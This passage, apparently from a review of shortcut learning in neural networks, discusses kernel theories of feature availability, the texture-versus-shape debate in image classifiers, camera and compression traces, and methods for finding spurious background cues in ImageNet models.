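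They then kept the data fixed and changed the network. The shortcut was 64 times as amplified as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85, and the bias grew as they added layers. Networks with a single hidden layer showed little bias if the layer was linear, but a clear bias if it used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Tanh units, which squash values into a fixed range, had a similar effect. One network can therefore use a feature about as much as its predictivity warrants while another, trained on the same dataset, overuses it. They normally trained for 100 passes through the data, and it is unclear how much of the bias would remain after much longer training.

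Nesting had the expected effect too. When both features had the same amplification, networks preferred the one that had passed through fewer random layers.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, each coloured according to the value of one feature. They gave the circle up to five times the area of the square and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive. Image backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, which may partly explain why networks use backgrounds so readily.

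### Birds and faces

Nobody can directly set the availability of a feature in photographs, so Hermann and colleagues first inferred it from a model's behaviour. They drew training sets from Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99 and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 did better on test images where bird and background agreed and much worse where they conflicted. The ideal classifier's performance changed far less. If the bird and the background were independent and could both be read perfectly, a predictivity of 0.99 would give odds of 99 to 1 and a predictivity of 0.95 only 19 to 1, so a classifier should follow the bird whenever the two conflicted. They concluded that the background was more available. They found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs, where the network had to predict the label "attractive" and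 smiling was the other feature.

That conclusion depends on ruling out predictivity as the explanation, so the team also altered the images. They enlarged the birds, removed patches of background, turned backgrounds grey, blurred them or added noise. Networks then relied more on the bird, and so did an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in which only the last layer was new. However, some of these changes also reduce predictivity. A background with all its patches removed contains no information about the label. Enlarging the bird is a cleaner test because some background remains visible, although it also makes the core feature more available.

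These results seem to disagree with what Kirichenko and colleagues found on the reversed version of Waterbirds, where bird and background misled a network about equally. Pretraining may account for much of the difference. Hermann and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 from scratch and report that pretraining on ImageNet helped.

### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain why nonlinear networks show the bias. The NTK is a function $k(x, x')$ that describes how much a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so learning amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel's eigenfunctions are the patterns that make up the network's output, and each one's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it.

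The argument runs as follows, with $a_s$ and $a_c$ for the amplifications:

1. Shrink each class to a tight cluster, centred at $(a_s\mu_s, a_c\mu_c)$ for one class and at the opposite point for the other.
2. Work out the eigenfunctions. A linear network has one that matters. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has two, after a quadratic formula replaces its exact kernel.
3. Rescale the availability of one feature slightly and compare the new prediction function with the old one, ignoring overall size. The more the function changes, the more sensitive the network is to that feature.

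In a linear network, rescaling only multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant, so the comparison shows no change for either feature. In a ReLU network it changes the mix of the two eigenfunctions. The difference in sensitivity between the features has the same sign as

$$a_s^2\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\mu_c^2.$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and mean. If the features are equally predictive, that is always the more available one. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, their means are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is more than about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, not its practical size. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, so the effect the theorem describes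 is very faint for small changes.

A simulation with the exact ReLU kernel and 50 training examples followed the same trend as the theory. But its clusters had a standard deviation of only 0.01, while in the main experiments the standard deviation was 1, about as large as the means.

The linear result is also weaker than it sounds. In terms of the hidden features, the theory's linear network predicts in proportion to

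$$a_s^2\mu_s z_s + a_c^2\mu_c z_c,$$

which gives an amplified feature far more weight. Rescaling makes no difference to the comparison in step 3, but the original function already leans on the more available feature. This can happen because the features never disagree within tight clusters, so the data do not settle how to weigh them. In the experiments the features did vary, which gives a linear model enough information to find the optimal weights. Least-squares regression, run to the end on such data, makes the same predictions however much one rescales a feature. This probably explains the low bias of the linear networks better than the theorem does.

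### Shortcuts in linear networks

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that linear networks do favour shortcuts. They model the training data as several clusters, most of whose examples contain the shortcut. Directions that belong to clusters with many examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

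The preference can also last. If the cluster means are at right angles, the converged network gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the length of its mean and $\bar{\sigma}^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 95% and 5% of the examples and means of length 1. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, a ratio of about ten. If the variance is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83, and as it approaches zero they become equal. Lim and colleagues therefore criticise the assumption of tight clusters in the earlier theory, because it hides this effect and real image data are widely scattered.

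Hermann and colleagues ask whether a network relies on a feature more than the best classifier for the training data would. The formula of Lim and colleagues describes the best linear function for the training data under squared error, which may itself rely on the shortcut. A linear network could therefore have no shortcut bias as Hermann and colleagues define it and still fail on the rare examples without the shortcut. The shortcut is strong in Hermann and colleagues' theory because its values are large, and in Lim and colleagues' theory because most of the examples contain it.

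Lim and colleagues also propose measuring availability in real networks by how closely a set of labels matches the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. In a pretrained ResNet-18, "shortcut labels" for Waterbirds and CelebA had higher availability than the true labels. But the team chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so a close match is less surprising. In a better test, which used digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 49. The measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true labels.

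A linear model can also be biased only for part of its training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ that always matches the label and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$ that matches it with probability $p$. The condition for simplicity bias is

$$\beta_s(2p - 1) > \beta_c.$$

The two sides are the speeds at which the weights start to grow from zero. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature for its weight to grow faster. In experiments with a toy dataset, the model's behaviour changed at this boundary. But if training fully minimised the squared error, the model would use only the core feature, because that feature always matches the label. Whether the spurious feature does harm therefore depends partly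 on when training stops.

### A core feature that no single number reveals

The kernel theories assume that a network's kernel stays fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, drop this assumption and follow a two-layer ReLU network as it learns new features. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers alone gives any information about the label. The third number by itself matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, so it is easier to use than the XOR rule but less reliable.

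At the start of training, the network's weights on both features grow by a similar proportion at each step. The spurious feature also gets an extra push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, because the network can detect its correlation with the label without combining two inputs. The spurious feature soon dominates, and once the network classifies the common examples confidently, they contribute little to further updates and the XOR feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the common examples and zero on the exceptions, even after the network has seen enough data that it would have learned XOR without the spurious feature.

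"Rare enough" means that $\lambda$ must shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. When exceptions are a fixed share of the data, simulations show that the XOR feature can eventually overtake the spurious one. Some units then carry the XOR feature and others the spurious one, which the network never completely forgets. For a simplified model with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the growth rate of the XOR feature,

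$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. If the XOR feature starts at a size of 0.01, it takes almost five times as long to overtake the spurious feature with 1% exceptions as with 10%. The result gives a mechanism for the delay that Qiu and colleagues measured.

This is consistent with the finding that linear networks show little shortcut bias. Hermann and colleagues compared their networks with an optimal classifier that was linear, so linear networks could match it. A linear network cannot represent XOR, so on this task it would have to use the spurious number. Nonlinear units add a shortcut bias when the best rule is linear, but a network needs them to use a core feature that is a combination of inputs such as XOR.

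### The amount of data and the optimiser

How much predictivity a network will give up for an easier feature also depends on how many examples it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to describe, plus $D$ extra bits for each of $N$ labels that it predicts imperfectly, for a total of $L + ND$. A complex core feature becomes the cheaper choice when

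$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

If describing the core rule took 3,000 more bits but saved half a bit per label, for instance, the switch would come at 6,000 examples. Marty and colleagues estimate $L$ from how quickly a network learns to use the feature on its own, so $L$ in effect measures availability and $D$ measures predictivity.

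They tested this on a variant of Coloured MNIST in which the digit predicted the label better than colour did. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on the digit. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

More data did not always help. In another version, each image also had a watermark, drawn from a collection that depended on the image's source. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many of them to benefit. Reliance on the digit peaked at a medium dataset size, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. A feature that is too complex to matter in a small dataset may therefore become harmful as the dataset grows.

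The training algorithm can also change the outcome. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions. The task is again digit recognition, with a single spurious pixel. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the dominant feature, and SGD gives the more robust network because it concentrates on the digit. When the pixel is bright, SGD concentrates on the pixel, and Muon does better because it learns both features at once.

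## Texture, shape and camera traces in image recognition

A photograph of an elephant shows the animal's outline and its skin texture, and a network can find the right label from either. Around 2018, researchers began to describe networks' use of surface texture as a shortcut. Later experiments cast doubt on how heavily networks depend on texture. In some tasks, texture is also the feature a model should use.

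### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture point to different labels. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the picture that supplied the texture showed many of them side by side. All four networks in the study could classify the source pictures correctly. The finished set had 1,280 images in 16 categories, including 1,200 images with conflicting shape and texture.

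Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose from the same categories. The score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all convolutional and trained on ImageNet, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the researchers instead created the conflict between shape and texture by filling one object's silhouette with another's texture, the networks were less biased towards texture. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how the images are made.

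Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself caused networks to rely on texture. A BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 limited to small image patches, included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, even with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The researchers then built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture carried almost no information about the class. When trained and tested on these images, the same BagNet scored only 10.0% on this measure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

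Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so the researchers concluded that the training images had produced the preference for texture. They suggested that standard networks use local textures as a "shortcut" because these are enough to do well on ImageNet.

They also argued that using shape makes a network more robust, but the evidence for this is mixed. The retrained network coped better with most of the distortions they tried, such as added noise. But on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, the retrained network had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. A network trained on both image sets did clearly better, at 69.3. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied training images rather than from shape bias itself.

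### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolutional networks have difficulty learning shape when only shape predicts the label. They trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, once with shape labels and once with texture labels. Their fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that both tasks had the same alphabet. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples for the large letter.

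Random cropping was one suspected cause of texture bias in networks trained on ImageNet. In each pass through the data, standard training cuts a random rectangle from every photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop of an elephant shows skin but no outline. Always cropping from the centre instead raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%, and also raised it in the three other networks tested. Random cropping makes shape less predictive in the images the network receives, even though the stored dataset stays the same.

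They then added simple distortions one after another. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
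| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent distortion | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network used shape more often than texture, but its ImageNet accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower. This drop is expected if texture reliably predicts the labels of ImageNet's test photographs. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches, which have little texture.

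The training objective and the architecture mattered less. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0% when trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching distorted copies of the same image. Ordinary training with labels and the same distortions gave 40.4%, so the distortions probably explain the improvement. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets a network weigh different positions by their content, left shape bias about the same (23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention).

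Texture-biased networks also encode shape. A linear classifier applied to the last convolutional layer could identify the shape in a conflict image 77.9% of the time for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The networks' outputs left out much of what earlier layers had extracted, as did those of the Waterbirds networks whose last layer Kirichenko and colleagues retrained.

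### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture pictures contain colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. Style transfer spreads the texture across the whole image, including the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

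They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning the form of individual parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified these versions of 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy on each version as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

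| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (with a ViT) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

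With basic training, ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weak and nearly three quarters when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

But the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52% of the original texture, while shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where tiles meet. A network could therefore appear less reliant on texture than it is. Comparisons within a column are safer because every network faced the same alteration. In one such comparison, better training alone raised ResNet-50's score under local shuffling from 27.6% to 61.8%.

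### Why the two tests disagree

The conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, while the suppression test measures how much accuracy it loses when one cue is weak and the rest still agree. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, then picks the class with the most points. It always labels a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", so its shape bias is zero. If the texture is removed from a real elephant, the network still gives "elephant" 2 points and every other class none, so it loses no accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network combined bird and background in roughly this additive way.

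Which test result matters more depends on how the images a model is used on differ from its training images. Fog or a cheap lens weakens texture, so the suppression test is the better guide in those cases. A sofa with an animal print has a misleading texture, which is closer to the conflict test.

The tests also define shape and texture differently. Style transfer can copy a piece of an ear or a wheel as part of the "texture", but the same piece would count as local shape in the suppression test. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the texture bias reported in the original experiment may have been a reliance on local shape.

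*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines another difficulty, the way shape bias is scored. A network that names the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Low numbers like these are common. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%. Limiting the choice to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. People also found many of the textures ambiguous. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.29 on texture and 0.73 on shape.

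Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the old test with 6,000 images from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. The new test presents shape and texture separately and scores how highly the network ranks the right label among all its labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. Adversarial training, which makes networks more resistant to tiny malicious changes to an image, seemed to strongly increase the preference for shape on the old images, but the new scores showed no increase in sensitivity to either cue.

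The new test does not put shape and texture in conflict, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which one the network would follow if they disagreed. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, which makes it less useful for testing those expectations. Still, it showed that among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, the more accurate ones were more sensitive to both shape and texture, which could not be seen from a ratio of the two.

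### Transformers, language and prompts

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches linked by attention, and early studies found that they relied more on shape than convolutional networks did. But in the suppression test, the plain ViT behaved much like a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods, so some of the earlier difference may have come from training. Architecture can still matter, since Kim and colleagues found that Swin, a transformer that combines information from gradually larger neighbourhoods, was more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT.

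Learning from language seems to make models favour shape. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, came closest to people in the suppression test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape on small conflict images when a classifier is trained with guidance from language.

A vision-language model also accepts written instructions, so it may be possible to choose which cue it uses after training. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested many such models on the original conflict images. On multiple-choice questions, the models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with about 60% for a CLIP encoder that many of them contain. In the models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the encoder passed on information about both cues, but the language model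 assigned almost all the probability to one answer.

Rewording the question moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. In general, models shifted more easily towards texture than towards shape. The widest range came from using the test images to search automatically for effective wordings, so users should not expect shifts that large. Instructions also have only a partial effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and report texture, the participants' shape bias was still about 70%.

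Newer models follow some instructions of this kind almost perfectly, while others have little effect. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested seven other conflicts. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, Gemma-4-12B answered with the written name in 6.6% of cases when asked a neutral question and in 98.7% when prompted to use the text. The conflict most relevant to texture combined the coarse light and dark areas of one image with the fine detail of another. Prompting Qwen3.5-9B to use the fine detail raised the share of answers that matched it only from 44.2% to 58.2%.

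A prompt can select a cue only if the image encoder makes it available to the language model, and several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the encoder's output. The researchers trained a few extra inputs for the encoder and left the rest of the model unchanged. These inputs brought the choice between coarse and fine detail, and between foreground and background, to 87–99%, compared with at most 68% for prompts on the same models.

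### When texture is the answer

A plush elephant has the outline of an elephant and the surface of fabric. The fabric is misleading for a model that names objects, but a model that sorts waste by material should use the fabric and ignore the outline. A cat with an elephant's skin likewise has no correct label until someone states the task, so the participants' instructions could truthfully say that no answer was wrong.

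Burgert and colleagues applied their suppression test to ResNet-50 networks in three fields, with five datasets in each. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, although the datasets varied widely and one, of chest X-rays, has no colour to remove. Networks for aerial and satellite images lost the most accuracy when texture was reduced. The researchers attribute this to the repeated surface patterns that define many land-cover classes, such as fields and residential areas. Training such a network on images repainted as in Stylized-ImageNet would remove a core feature.

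A network can rely heavily on a cue that is spurious. The aerial networks also lost accuracy without colour, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to correlations between colours and types of land. A correlation between green and farmland, for example, may not hold after the harvest. They also cite a warning by Lucieri and colleagues that pushing networks towards shape could hinder the diagnosis of skin lesions, where the cues need to be considered together.

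### Traces of cameras and compression

Photographs also contain features that people can barely see, if at all. Lenses and sensors leave small regularities in the pixels, as do resizing, sharpening and JPEG compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in the outputs of 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from those numbers alone, how an image had been processed. With the best encoders trained on captioned images, it identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two.

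Identifying the camera's manufacturer was harder. The researchers masked the central 95% of each picture so that its subject could not be used as a clue. Accuracy was above 20% with every caption-trained encoder and above 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

To test whether the traces interfere with recognition, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Some encoders succeeded almost every time when the wrong photographs came from the other type of camera, but accuracy could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the query, because sharing a camera type made their encodings more similar to the query's. Similarly, shared compression settings could help recognition when the images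 were of the same class and hurt it when they were of different classes. Caption-trained encoders were the most affected, and self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions, were generally the least.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. For instance, football pictures in a large collection of captioned web images tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. To test the explanation, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 mild JPEG settings and recompressed the images, varying the probability that an image received its class's setting rather than a random one.

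As this probability rose, a ResNet-50 encoded compression more strongly. Its accuracy eventually fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and compression. Whether the compression marks helped or harmed the network therefore depended on the test data. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the researchers had manipulated only compression. This suggests that it had learned to use fine pixel patterns more generally.

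The network trained normally on ImageNet and those trained on data where camera traces correlated strongly with the class all encoded the traces in their early layers. In deeper layers, the traces became harder to recover in the normally trained network but easier to recover in the others, because those networks used the traces to predict the class.

The harm under normal training was modest. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the most and least favourable arrangements of JPEG compression, and by 3.5 points between the two camera arrangements. Adding colour distortion, greyscale conversion and blur to training roughly halved both gaps but reduced overall accuracy from 78.2% to 77.3%. These additions also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Weaker camera traces may not explain the improvement on sketches, because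 Hermann and colleagues had obtained a similar one by using colour distortion and blur to reduce texture bias.

When the task is to identify which camera took a picture, or whether a camera took it at all, these marks are the core feature and the picture's subject may be a distraction. Stojnić and colleagues used similarities between image encodings to separate real photographs from generated ones. The ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet averaged only 57.3% on this two-way choice, and the networks trained with strong compression correlations did better. Removing the traces to improve object recognition could therefore make an encoder less useful for detecting fakes.

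## Photo backgrounds in ImageNet classifiers and in CLIP

Waterbirds was built around a chosen spurious feature, so researchers knew in advance what to test. The correlations in ImageNet were unplanned, and its 1,000 classes have about 1,300 training photographs each, too many for a person to search for cues that a model might use. Researchers have therefore used trained networks to help them search, and their findings depend partly on the network. This dependence on the network also affects CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs on which CLIP models seemed to rely on backgrounds more than ImageNet-trained models do.

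### Neurons as detectors

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, searched through the neurons of a single ResNet-50. They used a network with adversarial training because its neurons tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. The last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of their activations. To find the neurons that contributed most to a class, Singla and Feizi calculated

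$$\text{importance of neuron } j = \bar{r}_j\, w_j,$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is the neuron's average activation on the training images that the network assigned to the class, and $w_j$ is its weight in the class score. They kept the top five neurons for each class.

For each neuron, five crowd workers then judged what pattern it detected. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to exaggerate the pattern. If most of the workers placed the pattern in the background or on a separate object, the neuron counted as spurious for that class. Across 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 class-neuron pairs spurious, including a neuron that detected fingers for the class "Band Aid". The procedure works best for features with a specific location in the image, and Singla and Feizi warn that it might miss a cue such as gender.

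Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs among 5,000, spread over 357 classes. They also used the neurons to sort photographs. The "spuriosity" of an image $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $S$ is the set of neurons judged spurious for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. An otter in rippling water scores high and an otter on land scores low. A model's "spurious gap" for a class is its accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

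Singla and Feizi had instead tested models by adding noise to the part of the image that contained the feature. Noise over the spurious regions lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on drakes (male ducks) by more than 40 percentage points, while noise over the core regions lowered it by less than five. But a noisy patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the noise itself may have caused some of the drop. Sorting avoids this problem because it leaves the photographs unaltered.

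### Do ImageNet models share the same cues?

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues measured the gaps of 89 models. All of them did worse on the images with weak cues, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Classes with a large gap in one model tended to have a large gap in the others, and the correlation between two models' gaps averaged 0.69. The team concluded that a model's spurious features depend far more on its training data than on how it learns from that data.

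The correlation is good evidence that the models do badly on the same photographs, but weaker evidence that they use the same cues. Every model's gap for otters comes from the same 20 pictures. If the ten otters on land happen to be smaller or half hidden by grass, every model will have a large gap, whether or not it uses water as a cue. The comparison between data and training methods is also lopsided, because nearly all of the 89 models were trained on ImageNet. The exceptions, the CLIP models, did better on the weak-cue images than their accuracy on the strong-cue images would predict.

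A more direct test is to show a model the cue without the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful only if it can make a model predict a class by itself. This is stricter than the definition of Murali and colleagues, under which a feature is harmful if it makes the training task easier. One example is the hummingbird feeder. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Four ImageNet models labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even when bees, which have their own ImageNet class, were sitting on the feeder.

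Neuhaus and colleagues also began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but they looked for combinations of neurons:

1. For each training image of a class, multiply every neuron's activation by its weight in the class score.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these products vary most within the class. The class score is then a constant plus a contribution $\alpha_l(x)$ from each component $l$.
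3. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, start from a plain grey image and change its pixels to increase $\alpha_l$. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class with the most confidence.
4. Have a person inspect those ten. A component is spurious if its generated image mainly shows something other than the object, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$ consistently contain that thing, and heatmaps mostly highlight it.

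One person inspected all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. The stricter criteria help explain why this is fewer than 630. The search also found features that the single-neuron method missed, including the feeders, graffiti on freight cars and the plants around koalas.

For their test set, Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the features and collected 75 photographs of each that do not contain the class object. They measured how well a model separates these photographs from ordinary test images of the class using AUC, the probability that the model rates a random image of the class as more likely to belong to it than a random photograph of the feature alone. The AUC should be close to 1 for a model that ignores the feature, and 0.5 means that the model cannot separate the two sets.

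A photograph entered the set only if at least two of four chosen models misclassified it, so those four share errors partly because of how the photographs were selected. The scores of other models are more informative. Among models trained only on ImageNet, a base-sized vision transformer (ViT-B) had a mean AUC of 0.850 and a larger network, VOLO-D5, had 0.882, so many of the cues also affect networks that weren't used in the selection. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 used in the search scored 0.630. Selection may have lowered its score, but another adversarially trained ResNet-50 that was not one of the four scored only 0.651.

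### More classes in the training data

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, made models rely less on these cues. The table gives mean AUCs on Spurious ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Neuhaus and colleagues had expected an improvement because ImageNet-21k has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds can no longer use one as evidence of the other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because flags still triggered the label "flagpole" fairly often.

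Part of the improvement may come from the models being better overall, since pretraining also raised the ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy from 81.1% to 86.0%. It is fairer to compare models with similar accuracy. VOLO-D5, trained without extra data, reached 87.1% accuracy and an AUC of 0.882, while the pretrained ConvNeXt-L reached 87.0% accuracy and an AUC of 0.910. Broader training data therefore still seem to help, but less than they appear to in the table.

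Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the spurious components with a method called SpuFix, which subtracts a component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. SpuFix raised the AUC of the ResNet-50 used in the search from 0.630 to 0.763 and reduced its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. To apply SpuFix to other networks, they looked for the direction in each network that varied most closely with the original component. The gains in these networks were much smaller. The AUC of the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet, for instance, rose from 0.850 to 0.859. The networks may share a cue but encode it in ways that are hard to match.

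### Cues that hurt their own class

A neuron that responds to flowers detects a core feature for the class "daisy" but a spurious one for "monarch butterfly". Wang, Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious features were also core features of some other class.

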